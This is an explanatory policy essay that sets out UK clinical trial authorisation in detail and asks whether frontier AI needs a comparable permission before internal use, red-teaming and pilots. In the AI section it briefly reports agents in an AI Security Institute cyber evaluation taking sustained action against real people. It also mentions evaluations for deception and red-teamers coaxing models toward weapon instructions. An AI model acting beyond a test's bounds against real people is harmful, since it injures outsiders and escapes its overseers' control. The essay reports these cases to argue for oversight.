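# Clinical trial authorisation in the UK and whether frontier AI needs a similar permission before pre-release testing

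## Permission to test and permission to sell

A company that develops a new medicine in the United Kingdom needs two separate approvals from the state. It needs a clinical trial authorisation before researchers give the medicine to anyone in a trial, and a marketing authorisation before it sells the medicine. Years usually separate the two approvals, and most medicines that enter a first trial never receive the second.

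The same distinction can apply to any product that might hurt people. A testing permission is the legal approval required before testing a product in a way that exposes people to harm, and a release permission is the legal approval required before offering it to the public. UK law requires neither for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached). The companies that train these models also test them, use them for company work and give selected outsiders access, often well before deciding whether to release them to the public.

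### A medicine from the laboratory to the pharmacy

When a compound might lower blood pressure, scientists first study it in cell cultures and animals to learn its chemical and physical properties and its effects on a living body. MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* puts the usual length of this stage at two to six and a half years. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide from the American medicines regulator, explains that such work answers basic questions about safety but cannot replace studies in the human body. The first people to take the compound therefore do so when the company still knows very little about how it affects humans.

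Starting a clinical trial is the first step that requires the state's permission. Under regulation 12 of the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004, which the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* explains, the sponsor must first obtain an authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee. The sponsor is the company or body legally responsible for the trial.

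The MHRA, an executive agency of the health department, regulates medicines, medical devices and blood components for transfusion. Its assessors read the laboratory and animal data and decide whether the evidence supports giving the compound to people. A research ethics committee is an independent panel that protects the rights, safety and dignity of trial participants. The Health Research Authority is responsible for these committees. According to its *Transforming the UK's clinical trial landscape*, each committee needs at least five members, including one lay member. Together, the members must have the experience to judge a trial's science, medicine and ethics.

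The law defines a trial broadly, as any investigation in human participants intended to discover a medicine's effects, identify adverse reactions or study how the body absorbs and gets rid of it, in order to find out whether the medicine is safe or works. Purely observational studies are excluded. Giving people a medicine to learn about it is covered even if nobody intends to sell it.

Once the sponsor has both approvals, it can begin phase 1, in which 20 to 100 people take the compound, by the FDA's figures. For a blood-pressure tablet they would usually be healthy volunteers, and for a cancer drug they would be patients with that cancer. The purpose is to find side effects and a workable dose. According to the NHS's patient guide *Clinical trials*, researchers start with small doses and increase them only if volunteers have no side effects or minor ones. Healthy volunteers have no medical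 need for the tablet, so any medical benefit from the risk they take goes to others.

Phase 2 tests the drug in people who have high blood pressure. ABPI Schools' *Clinical trials*, teaching material from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, gives the usual number as 100 to 400, while MSD Manuals gives up to 100. Researchers look for short-term effects, narrow down the dose and keep recording side effects. The FDA warns that these studies are still too small to show whether a drug will benefit patients.

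That is the job of phase 3, in which researchers compare the new tablet with an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). The FDA gives a range of 300 to 3,000 participants over one to four years. ABPI Schools gives 1,000 to 5,000 as typical and mentions trials of 15,000 to 20,000. Phase 3 also produces most of the safety data, because a larger trial is more likely to reveal rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one in every thousand people who take the tablet, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 5 per cent in a phase 1 trial where 50 people take it and about 95 per cent in a phase 3 trial where 3,000 do.

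The phases often overlap, but Regulation 12 applies to every trial, so a sponsor that runs a separate trial for each phase needs a new approval each time. The "first permission" is therefore a series of approvals, each based on the previous trial's results.

The second permission, to sell the medicine, comes after the trials. The company sends its results to the MHRA, which assesses the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Under regulation 46 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012), nobody may sell or supply a medicine, or offer to, unless it has a marketing authorisation or one of a few equivalents, such as the registration for traditional herbal products. Cancer Research UK's *Access to treatment* explains that a medicine with a marketing authorisation is also called "licensed" or "approved", and that all these terms mean the same thing. A separate decision about whether the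 NHS will provide the medicine depends on value for money and doesn't affect whether the company may sell it. Safety monitoring continues after sales begin, because some side effects are too rare to show up even in a large trial.

### What each permission protects

Permission to test protects the people in the trial, while permission to sell protects the patients, possibly millions of them, who will take the medicine later. Neither can replace the other, because refusing to license a dangerous drug comes too late for a volunteer it injured in phase 1, and approval of a careful trial in 50 people provides almost no evidence about whether pharmacists should sell the drug.

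The two permissions also rest on different evidence. When the MHRA considers a marketing authorisation, it has human data, often from thousands of patients, and can expect the company to show that the medicine meets set standards of safety and effectiveness. When it considers a first trial, it has no such data and cannot reasonably demand proof of safety in humans, because only a trial could supply it. The standard for permission to test therefore has to be lower than the standard for permission to sell. The FDA describes the aim of its equivalent review as protecting volunteers from "unreasonable and significant risk", so it accepts that some risk will remain.

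The permission to test also covers far more products than the permission to sell. By the FDA's estimates, about 70 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 go on to phase 2, about 33 per cent of those go on to phase 3, and 25 to 30 per cent of those get past phase 3. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. These figures are American and rough, but they mean that the great majority of medicines tested in people never go on sale, so of the two permissions, the permission to test is the one that protects the volunteers who take them.

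The two permissions are connected because the permission to sell creates a demand for trials, and the permission to test governs how sponsors carry them out. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe the regulation of medicines as a system of required minimum experiments combined with a possible state veto. In their account, companies pay for tests on an enormous scale because they earn nothing from a new molecule until a regulator authorises it, and the authorisation depends on test results.

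### A frontier model from training to public release

To make a frontier model, a company (the developer) first runs huge quantities of text and other data through a computer program and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the data well. Further training then shapes the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

Evaluations are structured tests, run during and after training, of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might measure whether a model can find security flaws in software, or whether it deceives the person using it. Some evaluations are little more than written exams and could not harm anyone outside the test. Others give the model tools, an internet connection and a goal, and let it act by itself, which the industry calls acting as an agent. The safety of these agent tests depends on how well the testers have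 closed off the test environment.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work inside the company, such as writing software, running experiments or helping to build the next model. In late November 2026, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and that evidence suggested this was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage aloud to MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the exchange.

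In external red-teaming, the developer invites outsiders to try to make the model fail or cause harm, for example by coaxing it into explaining how to build a weapon. The developer can then fix the weaknesses they find. A limited pilot gives selected outside users, perhaps a few business customers, access to the model before public release or instead of it. Unlike red-teamers, pilot users want the model to work, and they may use it on their own systems and their own customers' data.

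Public release lets anyone use the model through an app or a paid connection. Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that these open-weight models are hard to control after release.

The stages do not have to follow this order. A developer's staff can use a model while red-teamers are still attacking it, and the developer can then train it further and start again. It can also keep the model for its own use instead of releasing it. A medicine needs the state's permission at two points, but a model in the UK does not need it at any stage. The Committee found that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

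The UK does have the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside government that tests leading models before and after their release. Founded in November 2023, it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by mid-2026. Its research includes whether models can assist cyber attacks and how reliably they behave as intended. AISI is the nearest thing to an MHRA for AI in expertise, but it has no comparable powers. The Committee states that AISI is not a regulator, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) AISI itself disclaims any wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers".

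AISI tests by agreement and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access only after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Anthropic had no legal duty to submit one. A medicine trial cannot lawfully begin if its sponsor sends the MHRA nothing, whereas a developer that sends AISI nothing can carry on testing, using and releasing its model.

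### Which permission to copy

Most proposals to regulate AI like medicines copy the permission to sell. The attraction is easy to see from Benamouzig and Carpenter's account, since a company that cannot release a model without test results has every reason to produce them. Proposals that do not lean on medicines often settle on the same moment. In Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, the company argues that the law should make government testing mandatory before the release of the most advanced models. (It also wants a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits altogether, which would reach back into development.)

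A release requirement of this kind does not cover models that stay inside the company, or the testing itself. A developer that never offers a model to the public never has to apply, however much work the model does internally. A rule that demands more evidence before release will also produce more evaluations, red-teaming and pilots. If no rule governs how developers run them, the release permission will have increased the activity that a testing permission exists to control. Such activity can do harm even when a government body runs it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, after which AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

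Several bodies have begun to look at this earlier period. AISI wrote in October 2026 that risks were now emerging "during AI development itself". In the United States, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. It proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. This would not amount to a permission, because the developer could start work without waiting for anyone's approval. The Commons committee comes closer to the distinction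 in medicines law. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, counting weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment separately from the lack of safety evidence before release.

The two permissions are independent in principle. Someone could hold that developers should be free to sell what they like but not to run dangerous experiments unsupervised, or the reverse. The question about permission to test is whether developers should need legal approval before they use a frontier model internally, give it to red-teamers or open it to pilot users, whatever they later decide about release.

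## How the UK approves a clinical trial

Ministers made *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* to implement a European directive. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* rewrote much of the 2004 text and took effect across the UK on 28 April 2026. The amendments replaced regulations 14 to 26 entirely, so regulation numbers in older guides often no longer match the current text. Some terms also changed, with a "subject" becoming a "participant" and an "amendment" to a trial becoming a "modification".

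### What needs approval

Whether a study counts as a trial depends on its purpose and method. Regulation 2 exempts observational studies only if the medicines already have a marketing authorisation and doctors prescribe them in the usual way. Doctors must also choose the treatment according to current practice rather than a research plan, and patients must not undergo extra tests or monitoring for the study.

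A researcher needs clinical trial authorisation to assign patients at random to one of two licensed blood-pressure tablets, even if doctors routinely prescribe both, but not to analyse the records of patients already taking one. The medicine's risk affects how closely the authorities examine the application, but not whether the sponsor must apply.

Regulation 12 bans anyone from starting a trial, causing one to start or conducting one without the approval of both the MHRA and an ethics committee. Nobody may recruit or advertise for participants until the committee has given a favourable opinion. The ban applies to individuals as well as companies, so it covers the doctor who gives the first dose. Under regulation 2, conducting a trial includes giving or prescribing the medicine, carrying out other medical procedures for the trial and analysing the results for side effects. It doesn't include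 preparation, so a sponsor can hire a clinic and train its staff while waiting for approval. Making or importing the medicine for a trial generally requires a separate manufacturing authorisation under regulation 36.

### What the sponsor files

The sponsor sends a single application, in English and with a fee, through the Integrated Research Application System, an online portal. The MHRA and the ethics committee both use this application. Schedule 3 lists its contents, and two of the documents contain most of the argument for the trial.

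The protocol sets out the trial's objectives, design, methods and statistics. According to *Clinical trials for medicines*, it should discuss the expected risks and benefits, justify any use of a placebo, define exactly when the trial ends and describe any care participants will receive afterwards. It should also explain how doctors can find out which treatment a participant received if they have a bad reaction.

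The other is the investigator's brochure, a summary of everything known about the medicine that is relevant to giving it to people. For a first trial, this is mostly laboratory and animal data. Once the trial begins, doctors also use the brochure to decide whether each serious reaction was unexpected, by comparing it with the reactions listed there.

The sponsor must also supply a dossier on the medicine, covering its quality, how the manufacturer makes and checks it, and the data from laboratory studies and any earlier human use. Assessors need to know how the manufacturer controls the product participants will take, because an animal study of a pure compound provides little evidence about the safety of a contaminated batch. The application also includes evidence of good manufacturing practice, any scientific advice from regulators, and all the information participants will receive before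 they decide whether to take part. If the sponsor leaves out any of these supporting documents, it must explain why.

Schedule 1 makes insurance or indemnity a condition of every trial. It must cover all liabilities of the sponsor and the investigator (the health professional who runs the trial at a given location) that may arise from the trial. An NHS indemnity scheme can meet the requirement. The sponsor therefore has to arrange cover before it gives anyone the medicine.

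The cover letter must describe any safety concerns the sponsor knows of and state whether the medicine has been given to humans before. The MHRA relies on the sponsor's evidence rather than repeating the animal studies, which is one reason the law makes it an offence to supply false or misleading information.

### Two reviews and one decision

The MHRA and the committee review the application in parallel, a procedure called combined review. In exceptional circumstances they can agree to take separate applications, though the trial still needs both approvals. For instance, if a trial is urgent, one review can start while the sponsor prepares for the other.

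The authorities first check that the application is complete, and they must finish this check within seven days. The Health Research Authority's guidance, *The approvals process for applications*, gives a target of one working day. If the sponsor cannot supply what is missing within the seven days, it has to submit the application again.

Regulation 17 requires the MHRA to consider the safety of the trial and the safeguarding of its participants. It sets no numerical limit on risk and doesn't list results that a medicine must achieve in animals, so the decision depends on the assessors' judgement of the evidence. They may also take into account a sponsor's failure to register an earlier trial or publish its results, if the sponsor hasn't put that right.

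The ethics committee must consider whether a trial's expected benefits outweigh its expected risks and inconveniences, taking into account the danger of the illness and how the trial differs from normal care. These benefits include those to other people with the condition; otherwise the committee could hardly approve a trial in healthy volunteers. The committee must also examine how the researchers will seek consent and protect the interests of participants and the general public.

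Neither body may approve a gene therapy trial, whatever its benefits, if it would alter a participant's germ line (that is, make genetic changes that the participant's children could inherit). The Regulations leave all other trials to case-by-case judgement.

Under regulation 18, the authorities must take all reasonable steps to reply within 30 days of confirming that the application is valid. They can approve the trial, with or without conditions, or decline to approve it. The committee must publish the conclusion of its opinion, favourable or unfavourable.

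If the authorities miss the deadline, the trial has to wait, because regulation 12 requires the sponsor to have both an authorisation and a favourable opinion. In the United States, by contrast, a sponsor that has applied to the FDA can generally proceed after 30 days unless the agency has ordered a "clinical hold". Both regulators can stop a trial they consider unsafe, but an overstretched regulator delays research in the UK and may let a trial proceed with too little scrutiny in the United States.

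Approval with conditions takes effect only if the sponsor meets them, usually before the trial begins. The sponsor doesn't have to report back unless the approval letter asks it to. *Clinical trials for medicines* explains that the authorities sometimes set a condition for a later point in the trial. If the sponsor hasn't met the condition by then, the approval is no longer valid, the trial must stop, and the sponsor has to apply for permission to restart.

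If the authorities do not approve an application at first, regulation 18A requires them to ask for the information they would need to reconsider. The sponsor has 60 days to answer or amend its application, and can ask for longer. The authorities then have 10 days to decide. If they decide against the application again, or the sponsor does not reply in time, the application is rejected. The sponsor must then submit a new application and pay the full fee.

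The ordinary process can take up to 107 days: seven for the completeness check, 30 for the first review, 60 for the sponsor's answer and 10 for the final decision. Most applications take much less. The HRA's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* gives an average of 41 days for combined review, less than half the average a few years earlier. That figure mostly reflects the older timetable, which gave sponsors 14 days to answer the MHRA's questions and unlimited time to answer the committee's, according to the HRA's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing*.

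A sponsor that disagrees with a refusal or a condition has 28 days to challenge it. The sponsor can challenge an MHRA decision under regulation 23 by putting its case, in writing or in person, to the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises ministers, or to another expert committee. It can appeal against an ethics committee's opinion under regulation 24, and a different ethics committee then considers the application afresh. That committee normally has 30 days to confirm the original opinion or give a favourable one, and the Regulations provide no further appeal.

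Approval also lapses under regulation 26 if the sponsor has not recruited anyone within 24 months, though the authorities can extend this period, for example for a trial in a rare disease. The limit stops a sponsor from relying on an approval many years later, when the evidence behind it may be out of date.

### The committee and its independence

The United Kingdom Ethics Committees Authority, a public body, sets up the committees and appoints their members, so the sponsor has no say in who sits on them. One member of each committee chairs it. Regulation 9 requires a full meeting to consider every application, with at least five members attending in person or remotely. One of them must be a lay member, someone with no qualification or professional experience in clinical research or healthcare.

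The sponsor applies to only one committee, however many hospitals take part. It therefore does not have to repeat the application around the country, and it cannot apply to several committees at once and use the most favourable answer. The Authority can change the kinds of trial a committee may consider, or abolish a committee that is failing to do its job.

The protection against bias is less explicit, because Regulation 9 contains no rule about members' conflicts of interest. Each committee writes its own standing orders and operating procedures, which the Authority must approve, so the Regulations do not specify how a committee deals with a member who has links to a sponsor.

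Applications for trials involving adults who cannot consent go to a separate committee if the trial has a location in Scotland and its chief investigator works there. Scottish ministers set up this committee under Scotland's incapacity legislation.

### Consent

Even after the MHRA and the committee approve a trial, each participant must give informed consent. Under Schedule 1 to the Regulations, they must decide freely, after learning about the trial's nature, significance, implications and risks. Participants normally consent by signing and dating a document. Someone who cannot sign can consent in front of a witness, and the 2025 amendments make clear that they can do so in sign language or by any other means of communication.

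A member of the research team must first interview the participant and explain the trial's objectives, risks and inconveniences. Participants can leave at any time without being disadvantaged. This right matters most in a long trial, where people may change their minds after several doses.

Some trials involve people who cannot decide for themselves. A parent or another person with legal authority consents for a child under 16, and a legal representative consents for an adult who lacks capacity. But in emergency medicine, a patient who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest may need the trial treatment before anyone can find a representative. According to CT Toolkit, a guidance site for people who run trials, ministers changed the law in 2006 to let researchers include such patients first and seek consent afterwards, in defined circumstances. An ethics committee must have approved the procedure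 in advance.

The 2025 amendments added a simpler form of consent for trials that hardly change a patient's care. Every medicine under test must have a UK marketing authorisation, and doctors must use it as that authorisation allows and as part of the patient's routine treatment. The patient must not receive any medication, intervention or diagnostic procedure solely for the trial. A comparison of two standard blood-pressure tablets at a GP surgery might qualify if the GP would have prescribed one of them anyway and the trial required no extra blood tests.

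The protocol for such a trial can set out simpler ways of informing patients and recording their agreement, along with the reason for using them. Researchers must still ask patients for consent, and patients can refuse. In *Simplified arrangements for consent principles published* (2026), the HRA states that consent must remain "informed, freely given, and explicit". The amendment reduces the paperwork where the trial adds little risk to ordinary treatment.

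### How scrutiny varies with risk

The same principle of proportion runs through the MHRA's own review. Since April 2026 some lower-risk trials have qualified for a notification route, under which the MHRA can authorise a trial without assessing it in full. Regulation 11A calls these notifiable trials. The sponsor must have made reasonable enquiries and know of no significant safety concerns about the medicine. The trial must also meet one of three conditions:

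- The medicine has a UK marketing authorisation, and the trial uses it either as authorised or in a way that established medical practice supports.
- The UK approved another trial of the medicine in the previous two years, for the same illness and by the same route into the body. That trial must have used at least the same dose, frequency and duration, and the manufacturing process must not have changed.
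- A regulator in the European Union, the wider European Economic Area or the United States has already assessed and approved the trial.

This route is never open to first-in-human trials, to trials of gene, cell or tissue therapies, or to trials involving children under 18 or people who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

Under these conditions, experience with the medicine at the relevant dose or another trusted regulator's review can replace a fresh assessment. A sponsor's general reputation doesn't count, so a company that has run a hundred safe trials gets no exemption for a new compound.

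The MHRA can still decide to carry out a full review of a notifiable trial, even if the trial meets all the criteria. According to the section of *Clinical trials for medicines* on notifiable trials, the sponsor submits the same documents as for any other trial, and within 14 days of validation the MHRA either confirms the authorisation or explains why a full review is needed. The ethics committee reviews every notifiable trial as usual, and the trial cannot begin before the combined decision. That decision can still take up to 30 days, so the route reduces the work of the MHRA's assessors but may not save the sponsor time. The reduced workload is useful if it lets assessors concentrate on trials where they are more likely to find a problem.

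The sponsor first decides whether its trial is notifiable and must document its reasons. This creates some risk of error or wishful thinking, which the MHRA tries to limit by checking eligibility and auditing applications. The MHRA can also reject an application as invalid if a cautious sponsor submits it for full review when the trial is eligible for notification.

The MHRA may want advice from outside experts on trials at the other end of the range. *Clinical trials for medicines* lists the warning signs in its section on expert advice, and several concern first-in-human trials. One is a new compound that sets off a chain of effects that could amplify itself beyond the body's control. Another is a compound that acts on the immune system through a poorly understood target. A third is a compound whose effects depend on features peculiar to one species, so animal studies are unlikely to predict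 what it will do in people.

Most of these signs concern gaps in knowledge. A compound that harmed no animals may still go to the experts, because the animal tests may not have predicted its effects in humans. This is sensible when no human has yet taken the medicine, because a test that finds no harm is reassuring only to the extent that it could have revealed the danger.

The sponsor of such a trial must write a separate paper for the experts. It has to justify the move from animals to people, the starting dose, the plan for increasing it, the choice of participants (especially healthy volunteers) and the clinic's facilities. A sponsor that expects to need this review should contact the MHRA at least 28 days before it applies. Consulting the experts extends the first review from 30 days to up to 120. If the authorities consult them again about the sponsor's answers, the final decision can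 take 40 days instead of 10. For gene, cell and tissue therapies, the final decision can take 70 days.

### Changing a trial after approval

An approval covers the trial that the sponsor described. The Regulations sort later changes by their likely effect, because doubling the dose or admitting sicker patients could expose participants to risks that the original review did not consider, while correcting a phone number does not justify a new application. Regulations 11 and 11B contain the definitions, and regulations 22 to 22C set out the procedures.

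| Type of change | When it applies | What the sponsor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | The change falls into none of the categories below | Keep a record and produce it if the authorities ask |
| Modification of an important detail | The authorities should know about it, but it does not significantly affect participants' safety or rights | Notify the authorities; no approval needed |
| Route B substantial modification | The sponsor knows of no new significant safety concern, and the change either is on a list in the Regulations or has approval from a European or American regulator | Apply; the MHRA may accept the sponsor's statement without further assessment, but the ethics committee still reviews the change |
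| Route A substantial modification | The change is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data | Apply for full review by both bodies |

The Route B list includes some scientifically important changes, such as a new primary objective. These qualify for the lighter route because they affect what researchers learn more than what happens to participants. A sponsor cannot rely on foreign approval to use Route B if the trial involves the first use of a medicine in humans.

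The authorities have 35 days to decide on a substantial modification once they have accepted the request as valid. If they ask for more information, the sponsor again has 60 days to reply, and the authorities then have 10 days to decide. Unlike with a new trial, they can refuse the request without first giving the sponsor that chance to reply.

Under regulation 21, the MHRA or the ethics committee can also require a change to a trial if it considers the change necessary for the trial's safety or scientific validity, or to ensure good clinical practice (the international standard for running trials, which UK law requires). It must give the sponsor at least seven days' notice and consider any objections. Faster powers exist for emergencies, when waiting a week could injure someone.

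The 2025 amendments also require the sponsor to disclose information about its trial. Under regulation 25, it must register the trial publicly before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner. Within a year of the trial's end, it must publish a summary of the results, whether or not they are favourable, and offer participants a plain-language version.

Companies worry that registration will tell competitors what they are developing. To protect commercial secrets, the regulation lets a sponsor ask to postpone publication by up to 30 months after the trial ends, and seek further postponements up to a total of 10 years. Phase 1 trials can get the first postponement automatically if the sponsor registers basic details on time. In exceptional circumstances, such as national security, the sponsor can obtain a complete waiver. The MHRA and the committee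 still see the full file, even when a new compound stays largely hidden from competitors.

### Offences and penalties

Running a trial without approval breaches regulation 12 and is a criminal offence under regulation 49. Regulation 49 also makes it an offence to depart from the terms of an approval, ignore a notice suspending a trial or breach the main duties on safety reporting. The 2025 amendments made it an offence to break the rules on modifications, or to fail to register a trial or publish its results. Under regulation 50, it is an offence to give the MHRA or an ethics committee information that is false or misleading in an important respect.

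The maximum penalty on conviction in a magistrates' court (or its equivalent elsewhere in the UK) is three months in prison, a fine up to the statutory maximum, or both. For a serious case that goes before a jury, regulation 52 raises the maximum to two years in prison, a fine with no stated limit, or both. Because the offences apply to any person, an individual researcher can go to prison, and a company can't prevent this by paying the fine. Regulation 51 provides a defence for people who took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise this defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

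Prosecution is rare by design. The MHRA's *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions* describes it as a last resort, after inspectors have tried to resolve the problem with the sponsor and the agency has considered formal action. The main formal tool is an infringement notice, which sets out the rule the sponsor appears to have broken, what the sponsor must do about it and by when. The MHRA must also inform the ethics committee. The maximum sentence of two years is modest for conduct that could kill someone, but sponsors also have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the MHRA, because they normally need its agreement for their next trial and eventually for a marketing authorisation.

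### How the permission moved earlier

Before the 2004 Regulations took effect on 1 May 2004, a company could give a new compound to healthy volunteers without the regulator's authorisation. The Medicines Act 1968 had defined a clinical trial as giving a medicine to patients when there was evidence that it might benefit them, so a first test in healthy people fell outside the definition.

The MHRA's *Description of the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* explains that the Regulations replaced the Act's provisions on clinical trials. The definitions in regulation 2 cover anyone who takes part in a trial, patient or not, so studies in healthy volunteers began to need the regulator's authorisation too.

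Before then, ethics review of these studies depended on the industry's own rules. In November 1996 an MP asked what the Department of Health and the medicines regulator did to keep phase 1 volunteers safe. The health minister John Horam cited guidelines from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (Hansard, 1996). The guidelines required companies to get approval from an independent research ethics committee first.

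*Clinical pharmacology studies in UK Phase 1 units* (2003), a survey with a response rate above 98 per cent, counted 629 studies under this arrangement in 1999 and 606 in 2000. Contract research companies, which run trials for drug developers, did most of the work. Ethics committees took 14 days on average, and the survey noted that regulatory approval was "not currently required". It presented its figures as a benchmark for keeping the UK competitive once the new law took effect.

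This history is a direct precedent for moving a testing permission to an earlier stage. Ministers extended the requirement to the first time a medicine is given to any person, before it is tried on patients and before a company applies to sell it. Companies in this field had been working under voluntary guidelines. However, ministers acted because the European directive required it, and independent ethics review was already established. The new law added a regulator's scientific assessment to that existing check, which is easier than creating both at once.

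Speed still matters to companies choosing where to run these studies. The HRA's *The approvals process for phase 1 healthy volunteer trials* describes a fast-track service in which ethics committees aim to give their first answer within 14 days, which was also the average a quarter of a century earlier. But the HRA starts counting seven days before the committee meets, and the company now also needs the MHRA's authorisation before the first volunteer takes a dose.

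## How a trial raises exposure in steps and how it is stopped

The MHRA and the ethics committee approve a protocol that sets the first volunteer's dose, how long the clinic waits before treating the next person, how quickly later doses rise and what will make the researchers stop. In a medicine's first trial in people, the sponsor chooses the first dose from animal and laboratory evidence, then uses the results from each small group of volunteers to judge whether the next group can safely take more.

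### Choosing the first dose

The older of two methods starts from harm in animals. Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest one that causes no observable harm. They convert it into an equivalent human dose and divide by a safety factor:

maximum starting dose = highest harmless animal dose × conversion factor ÷ safety factor

The conversion usually goes by body surface area, because small animals tend to clear a drug faster for their weight than people do. The sponsor multiplies the animal dose by a standard factor of about 0.16 for a rat, 0.32 for a monkey and 0.54 for a dog. If a new blood-pressure compound does no harm to rats at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight or to dogs at 20 mg/kg, the human equivalents are 8 mg/kg and 10.8 mg/kg. The sponsor divides the lower figure by 10, which gives 0.8 mg/kg, or 56 mg for a 70 kg person.

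Sims, an AstraZeneca scientist who sat on a British industry taskforce on early trials, sets out the American regulator's 2005 version of this method in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. By default, the sponsor uses the species that gives the lowest human dose, but it should choose another if that animal's biology is closer to ours. The safety factor is normally at least 10. Finally, the sponsor adjusts the result in light of the dose it expects to have a pharmacological effect.

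The method works badly when a drug hardly acts on the animals, since a monkey that doesn't respond to a drug will tolerate almost any amount of it. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) cites a November 2005 warning from the Academy of Medical Sciences that a drug can be so selective for its human target that it has little effect in the species used for safety tests, and that this is true of most monoclonal antibodies. These are laboratory-made versions of the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise its targets.

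The second method starts from the smallest dose that should have any biological effect in a person, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. Sims's case for it is that a trial should begin with "the lowest dose you think is active" and not with the highest dose you think is safe. One way to estimate this is to expose human cells to the drug in a dish, find the lowest concentration that changes their behaviour, and calculate the dose that would produce the same concentration in the blood:

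starting dose = lowest active concentration × volume of blood plasma ÷ body weight

Another way is to estimate how many of the drug's targets it will occupy. Many drugs work by attaching to receptors, which are proteins on or in cells that pass on signals. If C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors, then:

share of receptors occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

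This approximation ignores the drug used up by binding, but it is close when there is much more drug than receptor. The sponsor must then decide what share of receptors the drug may acceptably occupy. A drug that blocks a signal may need to occupy 90 per cent of its receptors to work, and that can be a reasonable starting point. For a drug that switches on immune cells, 90 per cent could cause close to the strongest response the body can produce, and Sims suggests staying below 10 per cent unless previous human experience or other good evidence supports more.

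These judgements make the second method harder to standardise, and Sims says there is no simple algorithm for it. The method can also produce a very low first dose, in which case the trial needs more steps, more time and often more volunteers to reach a useful dose. Sims recommends calculating both figures and using them together to choose the starting dose.

### Small groups and rising doses

In a cautious trial, researchers give the first dose to one volunteer and wait long enough for a reaction to appear before treating anyone else. If the drug is dangerous, one person is hurt instead of a whole group. The right wait depends on the drug, because a reaction to an infusion may appear within an hour, while liver damage can take days to show up in a blood test.

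The rest of the group follows, and if all goes well, a new group starts on a higher dose. The Royal Statistical Society used a freedom of information request to obtain the designs of 87 first-in-human trials that the MHRA approved between 2004 and 2006. Of the 49 in healthy volunteers, 34 compared the medicine with a placebo or another control. The typical trial of these had six groups and 48 volunteers, 36 of whom received the medicine. Its first group had eight people, six of them on the medicine.

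Before each dose increase, the researchers check the results so far against stopping rules in the protocol. A rule may set a maximum dose, or end the increases once a certain number of people have side effects of a given severity or blood tests show a warning sign, such as a rise in liver enzymes. For the blood-pressure tablet, the researchers might stop if two of the six people taking it became faint on standing. Test results can protect the next group only if they arrive before that group takes the drug. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every protocol also state how long the laboratory takes to return the results that determine safety.

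Escalation is necessary because researchers can learn little about a useful dose from a first dose chosen to do almost nothing. Sims points out that it also means volunteers will eventually take enough to feel the drug's effects, however low the starting dose. The risk of each step depends on how sharply the response rises with the dose. With some drugs the effect builds gradually over a thousandfold range of doses, and with others it goes from almost nothing to nearly the maximum over a much narrower range, so that doubling the dose could produce most of that increase.

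Sims suggests building a mathematical model from the laboratory data, correcting it with the first volunteers' results and adjusting later doses to fit the corrected model. Researchers can also split a dose over several days. For example, they could give 10 per cent on the first day, 30 per cent on the second and 60 per cent on the third, which leaves them two chances to stop before the volunteer has received the full dose.

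Most early programmes then repeat the process with people who take the drug every day for a week or more. A dose that is harmless once may cause harm when repeated, because the drug or the damage it causes can build up in the body.

### TGN1412 at Northwick Park

On 13 March 2006 six healthy men received a monoclonal antibody called TGN1412 at a private trials unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital in London. By midnight all six needed intensive care. The German company TeGenero had developed the antibody and sponsored the trial. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the unit.

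The antibody TGN1412 attached to CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells, and activated them. Based on experiments in rodents, TeGenero expected it to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system, but most human T cells carry CD28. In the volunteers, the antibody set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins into the blood and cause inflammation throughout the body. The NZ Herald reported that one man lost his toes and some of his fingers.

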